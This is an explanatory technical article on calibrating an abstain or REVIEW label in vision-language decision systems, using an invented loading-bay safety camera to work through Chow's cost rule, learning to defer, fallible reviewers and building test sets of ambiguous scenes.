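# Calibrating an abstain or REVIEW label in vision-language decision systems

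## What a REVIEW label does and what calibrating it means

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video with text and answers in text. An operator can use one to make decisions about scenes by giving it a picture and a list of permitted answers, then acting on the answer it picks. This works badly when the picture doesn't contain enough information to decide, because the model still has to pick from the list. A REVIEW label is an extra answer that lets the system decline to decide and pass the scene to a person. The idea is much older than VLMs. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls it the reject option and cites work on it from 1970. Other researchers say that a model "abstains" when it does this.

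Calibrating a REVIEW label involves two tasks. The first is getting the model to return REVIEW on ambiguous scenes and only on those. The second is checking that the model's stated confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct. Because both tasks are called calibration, it is easy to do one and assume that both are done.

### The path of one scene

In an invented example, a camera hangs over a loading bay where forklifts drive in and out of lorries. A program sends each image to a VLM, with a prompt containing the site's safety rule and an instruction to return one of three labels. SAFE lets work go on, UNSAFE stops it, and REVIEW calls the shift supervisor.

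A scene is clear when the visible evidence settles the decision. An empty bay is SAFE, and a person standing in front of a moving forklift is UNSAFE. A scene is ambiguous when the visible evidence supports two or more readings that call for different decisions. For example, a strip of orange high-visibility cloth behind a stack of pallets may be worn by a worker crouching in the forklift's path, or it may be a vest on a hook. If the cloth could only be an empty vest or a tarpaulin, the image would still be uncertain, but the decision would be the same either way, so nobody would need to call the supervisor. *HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) uses nearly the same definition of ambiguity and adds that one of the readings must be unsafe.

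The steps between picture and action can be simple. In Ortiz (2026), *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, a program sends the model a series of video frames in time order, a question and five answer options. The model returns a structured record: the chosen option, a confidence between 0 and 1, a yes-or-no flag for abstaining, and the range of frames that supports the answer. Code outside the model accepts the answer only if the record is readable and contains both an option and a confidence that reaches the threshold, the score below which a scene goes to REVIEW. Everything else counts as an abstention. This rule is useful in the loading bay because a garbled reply results in a call to the supervisor and cannot pass for SAFE.

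The confidence in that record is a stated confidence, meaning the probability of being right that a model writes out with its answer. The model generates it as text, like the rest of the reply. A program can also take a score from the model's token probabilities. A VLM writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the prompt asks for a single letter, S, U or R, a program can read the probabilities of those three letters and rescale them to add up to one. Ortiz does this with the letters of the five answer options. The result shows how the model divided probability among the letters, but the operator has to measure whether it also shows how likely the top letter is to be right.

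### Who chooses REVIEW

REVIEW can enter this path at two points. In the three-label design, the model itself chooses REVIEW as one label alongside SAFE and UNSAFE. In the threshold design, the model always answers SAFE or UNSAFE, and outside code turns answers with low scores into REVIEW. Hendrickx and colleagues call these an integrated and a dependent rejector. (They also describe a separated rejector, a filter that runs before the model and never uses its output. A program that catches black or badly smeared frames would be one.)

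The three-label design is attractive because training can shape deciding and declining together, so that each adapts to the other. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, however, the builder needs to know the model well and may have to devise a new way of training it. VLMs make the design easier to build, because a sentence in the prompt is enough to create the label. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, told models to return "unknown" for any image they could not confidently classify. The prompt in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) goes further by telling the model to abstain if critical evidence is hidden, too small, blurred, cropped out or absent, and to give the reason. With that reason, a supervisor would know to check the pallets.

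Adding a REVIEW label does not make a model use it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that VLMs rarely abstain under standard prompting. An operator who wants more REVIEWs from a three-label system can reword the prompt or train the model further, but neither gives fine control over how often the model chooses REVIEW.

The threshold design gives fine control and works with a model that the operator cannot retrain. Ortiz's program records the model's own abstain flag but does not use it, so the system's designer controls every abstention and can audit it afterwards. However, the design depends entirely on the score. If the orange cloth scores as high as the empty bay, no threshold will separate them.

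Reddy and colleagues also object to scores because an answer with low confidence attached, such as "SAFE, 55%", is still an answer and may still be harmful advice. This seems right when the answer goes to a person or a machine that may ignore the score, but the objection is much weaker when code replaces the answer with REVIEW before anyone acts on it. An operator can also combine the two designs and call the supervisor if the model chose REVIEW or if the score was low.

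Under any of these arrangements, the system decides some scenes itself and hands over the rest. Coverage is the share of scenes it decides, and risk is its error rate on those scenes. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a trade-off in which lowering coverage can reduce risk. A system that sent every loading-bay image to the supervisor would make no errors but would be useless. The right coverage depends on how much effort a review takes relative to the harm a mistake causes.

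The operator needs a calibration set of labelled scenes, kept out of training, to set the threshold or correct the scores. Training scenes are unsuitable because the model has been fitted to their labels, so its scores on them may look better than its scores on new images.

### Two questions under one word

*Calibrated* usually describes confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes calibration as making the probability attached to a label reflect how likely the label is to be correct. If confidence is calibrated, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. An operator can check this even for ambiguous scenes, provided someone inspects the pallets afterwards and records what was there.

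Two figures measure whether a system assigns REVIEW to the right scenes. Review recall is the share of ambiguous scenes it labels REVIEW, and the needless review rate is the share of clear scenes it labels REVIEW. An operator needs both, because a system that always answers REVIEW has perfect review recall but also labels every clear scene REVIEW.

Suppose the loading-bay model gives every label 90% confidence, for the empty bay and the orange cloth alike, and 90% of its labels are right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to call the supervisor, because a threshold below 90% sends nothing to REVIEW and a threshold above 90% sends everything. The score lacks discrimination, which is how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values.

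Suppose the model states 99% confidence in its labels for clear scenes and 95% in its labels for ambiguous ones. A threshold of 97% sends every ambiguous scene and no clear scene to the supervisor, which is as good as a REVIEW label can get. But if only 90% of the labels given at 99% are right, the stated confidence is much too high, and a manager who plans for one error in every hundred of those labels will get about ten.

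The overconfident model is easier to fix than the one that writes 90% every time. The operator can use the calibration set to measure how often the overconfident model is right when it writes "99%", then correct the figure. This doesn't help the other model, because a rule that changes one number into another would give all its answers the same new score.

The literature also uses "calibration" in two other ways. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) uses "coverage-calibration" to mean finding, after training, the threshold that yields a chosen coverage. Reddy and colleagues use "calibration" for a stage of the model's reasoning in which it checks whether the scene it has just described contains enough evidence for a conclusion. This second use is closer to the question about REVIEW than to the question about percentages.

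### Three sources of error

A wrong label can have causes that look identical in the error log and need quite different repairs.

In the orange cloth case, the image does not show enough to determine the answer, and more training images from the same camera will not reveal what is behind the pallets. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that extra training data does not help when the input lacks the features that would determine the answer. A new observation does help, whether it comes from a second camera or from a supervisor who walks over. The review therefore has to give the person information the model did not have, because a supervisor who receives the same still image on a phone is also guessing.

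In other cases the scene is clear, but the model lacks the knowledge to interpret it. Suppose the dock has a steel hook that holds a lorry in place during loading, and the image plainly shows the hook hanging loose. A dock worker would stop the forklift, but a model with no such hooks in its training data may answer SAFE. The fix is to train on labelled images of hooks, explain the hook in the prompt, or use a better model. Until then, REVIEW can be an unreliable stopgap. Wang and Nalisnick warn that on specialist images a model may lack the knowledge even to notice an ambiguity. The stopgap also distorts the figures, because the scene is clear by definition and sending it to the supervisor raises the needless review rate, even if the model would otherwise have got it wrong.

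Reddy and colleagues distinguish this kind of misreading from another failure that produces the same wrong label. A model may describe the scene correctly, including the cloth and the pallets that hide whatever is behind it, and still answer SAFE. More training in recognising cloth wouldn't help that model. It needs training in recognising when a correct description doesn't give enough information to decide.

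Finally, the question or the policy may be incomplete. Suppose the image shows a mechanic standing in the bay beside a parked forklift, and the site rule bars anyone without a permit. Everything in the scene is visible and familiar, but the image does not show whether the mechanic has a permit. A permit list would supply that information. The rule might instead bar "pedestrians" without saying whether a lorry driver who has left the cab counts as one, which only the people who wrote the rule can settle.

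*RuleSafe-VL* (2026) builds this distinction into a test of content moderation. Experts label each case of image and text "decidable" or "underdetermined" under written rules, and an underdetermined case gets no outcome until someone supplies the missing facts about audience or purpose. Reddy and colleagues exclude such cases from their ambiguous images, which must be ambiguous even without the prompt and for reasons that don't depend on a person's intent, credentials or permissions. An operator may well want REVIEW for both the mechanic and the cloth, but would be wise to log them separately, because a second camera might help with the cloth but can't supply a missing permit.

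Disagreement among human labellers also has different causes that need to be separated. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) recommends clearer instructions where labellers have misunderstood the task, and a better policy where the policy is ambiguous. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), low agreement on a large scale probably means the items are ambiguous or impossible to label. Managers who treat it as carelessness will correct the labellers without fixing the problem.

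### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Much of the research sorts these cases using two older terms: aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the thing itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin toss with an unfamiliar word. Nobody can tell whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails. Someone who knows no Swahili is just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary. Researchers usually summarize the difference by saying that more information can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

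By that summary, the uncertainty in the orange cloth example seems aleatoric and the uncertainty in the loose hook example seems epistemic. The mechanic example fits neither term. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, discuss users who leave out part of their request and conclude that uncertainty about the task is "neither strictly aleatoric nor epistemic".

Uncertainty that is irreducible in one set-up may be reducible in another. If pallets block a camera's view, for example, a second camera would show what is behind them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman hold that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have meaning only relative to a fixed set-up, because two classes that overlap when a model has one measurement may be separable when it has two. *JUCAL* (2026) likewise notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty in practice.

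Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, also challenges the division by proving that some epistemic uncertainty survives any amount of ordinary training data. To adapt the construction to the loading bay, suppose the bay has two doors, each with a signal lamp, and every training image comes from door 1. Green at door 2 might mean "lorry locked in place" or "free to drive off", depending on how an electrician wired it. One labelled image of door 2 would settle the meaning, which no number of extra images of door 1 could do. Young therefore distinguishes three classes: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data removes, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source removes.

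VLM researchers also disagree on how to classify uncertainty from unclear images. *FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) classifies both visually ambiguous regions and underspecified questions as aleatoric. *Certainly Uncertain* (Chandu, Li and colleagues, 2024) classifies details missing from the image as epistemic and unclear questions as aleatoric. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also discusses ambiguous images in terms of epistemic uncertainty. A method for detecting "aleatoric uncertainty" may or may not cover unclear images such as the orange cloth, so an operator has to check its definitions.

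Kirchhof and colleagues suggest starting from the practical task, such as abstention, and using whatever uncertainty estimates help with it, without worrying about what to call them. That order seems right for a REVIEW label. For each scene, the operator can ask what would remove the doubt, and the answer also determines who should review it. Someone who can walk to the pallets should check the cloth, and whoever wrote the site rule should answer the question about the lorry driver.

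## When review costs less than deciding

Having a supervisor check a stack of pallets lowers the chance of a mistake, but it takes the supervisor away from other work and may leave a forklift idle. Whether the check is worth the time depends on how likely the model is to be wrong, how much harm the mistake would do, and how good the reviewer is.

C. K. Chow worked on machines that read printed characters. The machines could reject a badly printed character, which then went to a rescan or a human inspector. In papers of 1957 and 1970, Chow set out the arithmetic for choosing between deciding a case and sending it to review. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

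### Chow's rule

Suppose that an error costs 1, a review costs d, a correct decision costs nothing, and the reviewer is always right. Let q be the probability of the most probable label. A system that decides should choose that label, because any other would be wrong more often. It will then be wrong with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost of deciding is also 1 − q. The review costs d whatever the scene shows. Deciding is therefore no dearer than review when 1 − q ≤ d, or

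q ≥ 1 − d.

If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the system should decide only when its best label is at least 90% likely to be right. With two labels, the better one is always at least 50% likely to be right, so a review that costs more than half as much as an error is never worthwhile.

Chow's 1970 paper also proves that d is a ceiling on the error rate. Each scene the system decides has at most a probability d of being wrong, so the average over those scenes can't exceed d and is usually well below it. At the threshold, d is also the fraction of additional reviews that prevent an error, so the lower d is, the more reviews it takes to prevent each one. With d at 0.1, sending another hundred borderline scenes to the supervisor prevents about ten errors, and the other ninety reviews confirm labels that were already right. With d at 0.01, a hundred more reviews prevent about one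 error.

The rule doesn't need an exact probability for every scene. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that only the side of the threshold matters. If a review costs 0.2, for example, the rule accepts both a label with a probability of 88% and one with 96%. Overconfidence causes mistakes when it puts a label on the wrong side of the threshold. If a review costs 0.05, the rule accepts all the labels on which the model writes "99%", but those labels are right only 90% of the time and should go to review.

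Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Leveraging Data to Say No* that, by Chow's result, the largest class probability is the best score for abstaining if the probabilities are calibrated. They add that calibrated probabilities are often impossible to get when a VLM writes free text such as captions, because nobody can list every possible caption and make the probabilities add up to one. A system with a short list of labels avoids that difficulty. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

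*Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same rule to language models. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested whether models can apply the rule themselves when the prompt states the costs, using three sets of text questions of varying difficulty and changing the penalty for a wrong answer. The models answered almost everything, even when the penalty was so high that the best policy was to abstain on most questions. The result may not carry over exactly to images, but it is a good reason to keep the costs in code outside the model.

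### Unequal costs

In the loading bay, missing a danger is far worse than stopping work unnecessarily. Chow's 1957 paper allows for such differences by assigning a separate loss to each kind of mistake. For example, it notes that misreading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than misreading it as a nine. The system calculates the expected loss of each possible answer, including rejection, and chooses the answer with the lowest.

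For illustration, let a missed danger cost 50, a false alarm 5 and a review 1, and let p be the probability that the scene is unsafe. The answer SAFE is wrong with probability p and UNSAFE is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected costs are:

- SAFE: 50p
- UNSAFE: 5(1 − p)
- REVIEW: 1

SAFE has a lower expected loss than REVIEW when 50p is below 1, which means p is below 0.02. UNSAFE has a lower expected loss than REVIEW when 5(1 − p) is below 1, which means p is above 0.80. Between 0.02 and 0.80, REVIEW has the lowest expected loss. Without a REVIEW label, the system would switch from SAFE to UNSAFE at p = 0.091, where 50p equals 5(1 − p), and would stop work over anything with more than about a one in eleven chance of being dangerous.

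The review band is lopsided. A scene that is 95% likely to be safe goes to review, because SAFE has an expected cost of 2.5 and a review costs 1. A scene that is 85% likely to be unsafe does not, because UNSAFE has an expected cost of only 0.75. Being ambiguous is therefore different from being worth reviewing. If the orange cloth behind the pallets is 85% likely to be on a worker, the image is still ambiguous, but the forklift should stop without a review. An empty bay is a clear scene, but if an odd reflection leads the model to assign a 5% probability of danger, the supervisor should check it. A system that minimises cost will therefore leave some ambiguous scenes unreviewed and send some clear ones to review, so its review recall and needless review rate will be worse than they could be.

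Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, applied the same calculation to a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon on a given day. They assigned a penalty of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review, and called the ratio illustrative. If the reviewer is always right, the two predictions need different review thresholds. A day classified as safe should go to review if its chance of error exceeds 1%, and a day classified as too warm should go only if its chance of error exceeds 33.3%.

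Their results also show how hard the low threshold is to use. With no review, a cut-off adjusted for the costs gave an average cost of 0.596 a day. Chow's rule, applied to the classifier's raw confidence, sent 31% of days to review and reduced the cost to 0.416. A more elaborate, learned estimate of the risk of error, which combined six kinds of signal, ranked errors slightly better but sent 44% of days to review and cost 0.567. Yu and colleagues point out that this method had to estimate risks of around 1% from 1,195 training examples. An operator in the loading bay has the same problem, since the system must distinguish a 1% risk of danger from a 3% risk, with very few examples of danger at either level. Across twelve other classifiers, however, the learned estimate beat Chow's rule on six.

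Catching more errors does not guarantee a lower cost. One older heuristic in the comparison sent 74.8% of days to review and caught 93.2% of the classifier's errors, the highest share of any method. But it cost 1.244 per day, more than the 1.0 it would cost to have a perfect reviewer check every day.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

So far the reviewer has been infallible. Suppose instead that the supervisor misses 10% of dangers and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe scenes. A review still costs 1, but it now also carries an expected 0.10 × 50p for missed dangers and 0.05 × 5(1 − p) for false alarms. The total is

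1 + 5p + 0.25(1 − p) = 1.25 + 4.75p.

Setting this equal to 50p and then to 5(1 − p) gives a new band for REVIEW, from about 0.028 to 0.385. The lower edge has hardly moved, but the upper edge has fallen by more than half because a supervisor who reviews a probable danger might now pass it as safe.

| Chance that the scene is unsafe | SAFE | UNSAFE | REVIEW, infallible supervisor | REVIEW, fallible supervisor |
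|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 4.95 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 5% | 2.50 | 4.75 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| 30% | 15.00 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 2.68 |
| 50% | 25.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 3.63 |
| 85% | 42.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 5.29 |

In the 50% row, labeling a scene UNSAFE costs less than sending it to the supervisor, even though the label is right only half the time and the supervisor is right 92.5% of the time. All of the label's errors are false alarms, which cost 5 each, while the supervisor's few errors include missed dangers, which cost 50 each. Comparing the supervisor's accuracy with the model's is therefore not enough when errors have different costs.

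Accuracy is still a useful first check. Yu and colleagues prove that review raises the whole system's accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the scenes sent to review. The reviewer may need to be very accurate, because a cautious system sends many scenes that the model would have got right. In the river study, they estimated that the reviewer would need to be about 93% accurate to break even. When they varied the reviewer's accuracy, the break-even point fell between 90% and 95%, as expected.

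Now suppose the supervisor guesses, and is right half the time on safe and unsafe scenes alike. The expected cost of the guess is the average of the expected costs of SAFE and UNSAFE, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. The review itself adds 1. REVIEW therefore has a higher expected cost than the better label at every value of p, and there is no band in which it is the best choice.

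The calculation assumes that the supervisor errs at the same rate on every image with the same true answer. This favors the supervisor, since the scenes sent to review are likely to be harder than average. To get realistic figures, an operator has to measure the reviewer's errors on those scenes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that check AI output, suggests plotting reviewers' error rates against their daily workload and keeping the workload below the point where errors start to rise. It also suggests occasionally inserting known errors into the review queue to see whether reviewers still catch them.

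### Scenes that nobody can settle from the image

Suppose the supervisor gets the orange cloth on a phone, in the same still image the model received, and estimates a 30% chance that a worker is behind the pallets. At 30%, UNSAFE is the label with the lower expected cost, 3.5. The program could have chosen UNSAFE from the model's own 30% estimate, so the review adds 1 to the cost without changing the decision.

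Review helps only when the reviewer has more information or more skill than the model. Skill is enough for the loose steel hook, which a dock worker would recognise even on the phone. For the cloth, the reviewer needs new information, which could come from walking to the pallets, getting another view or waiting a few seconds in case somebody stands up.

If none of this is possible, the system should return whichever label has the lower expected cost. At the costs used here, that means stopping work whenever the chance of danger is above 0.091. Most scenes that people would call ambiguous are above that threshold, so the system would stop work for most of the scenes that REVIEW is meant to catch. Review recall counts the cloth scene as a success as soon as it reaches the supervisor, which is only right if the supervisor can find out more.

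A site may have other reasons to send such scenes to a person, such as wanting somebody to be accountable for the decision. That may well be a good reason, but accountability is a separate benefit and won't reduce the number of wrong labels.

### Learning to defer

A reviewer's advantage over the model varies from scene to scene. The supervisor may be very accurate on hooks but unreliable on blurred night images. Learning to defer is a family of methods that compare the model with the reviewer on each case, rather than considering only the model's uncertainty.

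*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the name "learning to defer". Its example is a melanoma detector that is very inaccurate on tumours that lack pigment. Chow's rule would pass these cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. The paper's training objective therefore counts the model's error when the model decides and the doctor's error when it passes the case on. If the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case, this objective reduces to ordinary rejection with a fixed penalty, which is the case Chow's rule covers.

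Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the best rule for the case where all errors are equally bad. The system should defer when q ≤ r, where r is the probability that the reviewer would be right on this scene. They note that a fee for asking is easy to add, and a fee of d changes the condition to q ≤ r − d. If the reviewer is always right, r is 1 and the threshold becomes Chow's, 1 − d.

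The quantity r is hard to estimate because the system has to do it from the image alone, before the review, and the reviewer may use information that the image doesn't contain. In the loading bay, the system would have to learn that walking to the pallets usually shows a reviewer what is behind them, but not whether a mechanic has a permit.

One approach is to train the classifier first, then estimate q and r separately and compare them. Mozannar and Sontag object that a classifier trained this way can't adapt to the reviewer. They construct a case with two groups of examples, where the reviewer is perfect on the larger group and the classifier is too simple to fit both. The classifier does badly on both groups when it is trained alone, but training it together with the deferral rule can send the larger group to the reviewer and fit the classifier to the smaller one. Their method adds a "defer"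 output to the classifier and rewards that output on training cases the reviewer got right.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, argue against training the classifier and the deferral rule together. A classifier trained this way is by design weakest on the cases meant for reviewers, so the system becomes unreliable when the reviewers are away. This seems a serious objection for a safety system, where a supervisor's absence shouldn't make the camera more dangerous. Keeping the parts separate also suits an operator who can't retrain the VLM but has a log of the supervisor's past decisions and their outcomes.

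Alves and colleagues train one model to predict the right label and another to predict whether a given reviewer will get a given case right. A third component assigns cases to minimise the total cost of errors, with different costs for different errors and a limit on each person's workload. Earlier methods for teams needed every reviewer's answer on every training case, but this one needs only one reviewer's answer per case. In tests on financial fraud alerts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. However, the nine fraud analysts were synthetic, because large public datasets with several reviewers' decisions are scarce. Madras and colleagues also used partly synthetic data. The mathematics of these methods is therefore much more certain than their ability to predict a real supervisor's mistakes.

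### Spending a limited number of reviews

A supervisor who has time to review only twenty scenes a shift can't review every scene in the band. Yu and colleagues prove that the best use of a fixed number of reviews is to rank the scenes by expected saving, which is the lower label cost minus the review cost, and review those with the largest saving first until the reviews run out or the saving reaches zero.

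In the loading bay, if the supervisor is always right, review saves the most when the probability of danger is p = 0.091. Either label then has an expected cost of about 4.55, and a review saves 3.55. Reviewing a scene with a 50% chance of danger saves only 1.5, the same as reviewing one that is 95% likely to be safe. Sending over the scenes where the model is closest to fifty-fifty is therefore a poor use of the supervisor's time.

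Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, reach a similar conclusion from the reviewer's side, with accuracy as the goal. Even if the reviewer is better than the model at everything, the reviewer should get the cases where the gap between them is widest, which may not be the hardest cases. For example, reviewing a scene where the model has an 80% chance of being right and the reviewer 99% is much more useful than reviewing a harder one where the chances are 60% and 62%.

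They also show that a limit on reviewer capacity acts as a "shadow price", an added cost per review high enough to bring demand down to what the reviewer can handle. If the added cost in the loading bay were 2, the effective cost of a review would be 3, and with an infallible supervisor the band would narrow to between 0.06 and 0.40. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, also let the added cost depend on the current backlog, although they assume that the experts are always right.

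### When people disagree about the costs

All of this depends on someone deciding that a missed danger is fifty times as bad as interrupting a supervisor. A safety officer and a haulage manager are unlikely to agree on that ratio, and neither has an obvious way to prove the other wrong. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the two costs may not even share a unit. Here, reviews would be measured in minutes and missed dangers in injuries. The same difficulty affects effective reliability, a score for systems that abstain, because someone has to choose its penalty for a wrong answer.

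One alternative to assigning a cost to review is to set a target error rate. The system then decides as many scenes as it can while keeping its error rate on them below the target. Another is to set a review budget, which fixes the coverage, and minimize the error rate at that coverage. Budgets date back to Chow's 1957 paper, which also derives the rule with the fewest errors for a given rejection rate. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends such a limit when nobody can put a precise cost on abstaining and the bottleneck is how fast people can process the rejected cases.

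Franc and colleagues prove that a review cost, a target error rate and a target coverage all lead to the same kind of rule. The system ranks scenes by their expected cost of error, decides those below a threshold and rejects those above it. Scenes exactly on the threshold may need a random draw to meet the target. Managers who choose a target therefore also set an implied review cost, which they can calculate afterwards. If all errors count equally and the target leads to a threshold of 98% confidence, preventing one more error at the margin takes about fifty more reviews. Managers may find that figure easier to judge than an abstract ratio.

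A target error rate has its own weakness, because it is an average and easy scenes leave room for risky ones. This is why Franc and colleagues' formula puts the threshold at or above the target risk. Suppose the site starts running the camera overnight and adds thousands of images of an empty bay. The error rate falls, so the system can decide more of the doubtful daytime scenes and still meet its target, even though those scenes are no safer than before. A fixed review cost avoids this problem because the decision on each scene doesn't depend on the others.

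Neither kind of target settles how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. A plain error rate counts them as equally bad, which is a strong assumption. *MOBA* (2019) describes a model that limits the share of cases the system rejects but still requires the costs of the two kinds of error. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids stating those costs by setting two limits on rejection rates. A site could also set a separate ceiling on missed dangers, which is probably the number the safety officer cares about.

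When people disagree about a cost, it helps to check how much the difference matters before debating it. Yu and colleagues repeated their analysis with the cost of a missed warm day set at values from 1 to 500. The same check is quick for the loading bay. With an infallible supervisor, the lower edge of the review band is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed danger, and the upper edge doesn't depend on the cost of a missed danger. If the manager sets that cost at 50 and the safety officer sets it at 100, the lower edge moves from 0.02 to 0.01 and the upper edge stays at 0.80. Their choice affects only scenes with a 1% to 2% chance of danger, and the operator can count how many of those the camera records in a week.

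## Building a test set of ambiguous and clear scenes

An operator can measure review recall and the needless review rate only on scenes already sorted into ambiguous and clear. Most image test sets don't make this distinction because they give each image one correct label.

Suppose such a set labels the orange cloth scene UNSAFE because a worker turned out to be crouching behind the pallets. A model that guesses UNSAFE gets a point. A model that returns REVIEW gets no point or, if the scoring excludes abstentions, the same treatment as a model that returns REVIEW for an empty bay. The operator can still calculate risk and coverage, but risk falls whenever the system abstains on scenes it would have got wrong, whether they are ambiguous or just hard.

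*Detecting Multimodal Situations with Insufficient Context and Abstaining from Baseless Predictions* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares two methods of abstaining on questions about everyday photographs. One predicts whether the model will be right, and the other, called CARA, looks for missing context. In one test both methods answered about 80% of the questions and got 41% to 42% of those wrong, so risk and coverage hardly distinguish them. But when people inspected samples of the questions each method had declined, they judged 69% of CARA's to be ambiguous and only 23% of the other method's, which means the other method was mostly declining questions that had a clear answer.

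### Disagreement among people

The obvious way to find ambiguous scenes is to ask several people what each one shows and see whether they agree. In CIFAR-10H, a collection of human votes on low-resolution photographs, voters split over whether one image showed a cat, a dog or a bird. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats such splits as a property of the image rather than voter error.

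People also answer visual questions differently. In examples from Liu and colleagues, they gave the brand of some laptops as "Apple" or "Windows", and gave "to rest", "to sit", "for fun" and "joke" as reasons why a woman was sitting in a refrigerator. Free-form answers exaggerate disagreement, since "to rest" and "to sit" are arguably the same reading. A choice between SAFE and UNSAFE avoids that problem, but voting still can't reveal ambiguity that no annotator notices. If every annotator sees an empty vest and none thinks of a worker, the vote is unanimous and the scene counts as clear.

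Small panels miss much more than that. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) models each annotator as a random draw who gives the positive label with probability p. If n annotators judge independently, the chance that they all agree is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 70% of people would call a scene unsafe, five annotators will all agree about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), and ten will all agree about 3% of the time.

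| Share of people who would say UNSAFE | 3 annotators agree | 5 agree | 10 agree | 20 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 37% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

This chance agreement distorts the scores of good systems. In a test set with 800 clear scenes and 200 that divide people 70 to 30, five annotators will all agree on about 34 of the 200, and the builder will label those 34 as clear. A perfect system will send all 34 to the supervisor, so it will have a needless review rate of 4%, entirely because of the test set.

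A larger panel is more likely to disagree on clear scenes, because any annotator can make a mistake. If each annotator mislabels 3% of clear scenes, a panel of five shows some disagreement on 14% of them and a panel of ten on 26%. Counting a scene as ambiguous only when at least two people dissent reduces these false flags. With ten annotators, that rule catches 85% of the 70-to-30 scenes and wrongly flags about 3.5% of the clear ones. With five annotators, it catches only 44% of the 70-to-30 scenes.

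All these figures assume independent judgements. Five forklift drivers from the same shift, trained by the same supervisor, may provide less information than five independent judges.

### Matched pairs

A builder can also make ambiguous scenes by changing one thing in a clear image to remove the deciding evidence, then keeping both versions. The lighting, camera angle and background stay the same. If a model returns REVIEW for both versions or for neither, it isn't responding to the evidence.

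Chandu and colleagues built part of their CertainlyUncertain benchmark this way. The benchmark contrasts answerable and unanswerable questions, and half of its roughly 178,000 questions are unanswerable. For the image pairs, one program masked an important object and another filled the gap with plausible background (inpainting). GPT-4V then wrote a question that could be answered from the original image but not from the edited one. This produced tens of thousands of edited images, far more than anyone could stage or find, each differing from its original in one known place.

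The pipeline also makes a lot of mistakes. A team member checked about 6,000 edited test samples and threw out about 1,200 for errors such as the object still being there or the question still being answerable. The check did not cover the training pairs, so a similar share of them may well be wrong.

Inpainting can also leave traces. In CertainlyUncertain, every inpainted image is paired with an "I don't know" answer, so a model could learn to detect the inpainting and ignore the evidence. Chandu and colleagues also tried inpainting random objects, so that the questions stayed answerable. Performance hardly changed, so they left those images out. This is some evidence that the models they tried didn't rely on the traces, but other models trained on the set still could.

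Artefacts can also change how a model describes an image. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) found that even visually coherent repairs led a captioning model to name different objects or attributes. Repeating the edits with a different tool is a useful check. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) did this for 1,306 scenes, using an inpainter based on a different principle, and got the same pattern of results.

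Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked their edits more thoroughly for *MissingBench-Verified*. They removed one essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar, from the object in each of 452 photographs. Three annotators saw all the edited and original images in random order, without knowing which were which, and said whether the part was visible. They also scored each image from 1 to 5 for signs of editing. The edited images averaged 2.8 and the originals 1.4, so people could see some traces of editing even in a carefully checked set. A simple classifier using one model's internal state could tell edited images from originals quite well, but Luo and colleagues could not establish whether it was detecting the missing part or the edit.

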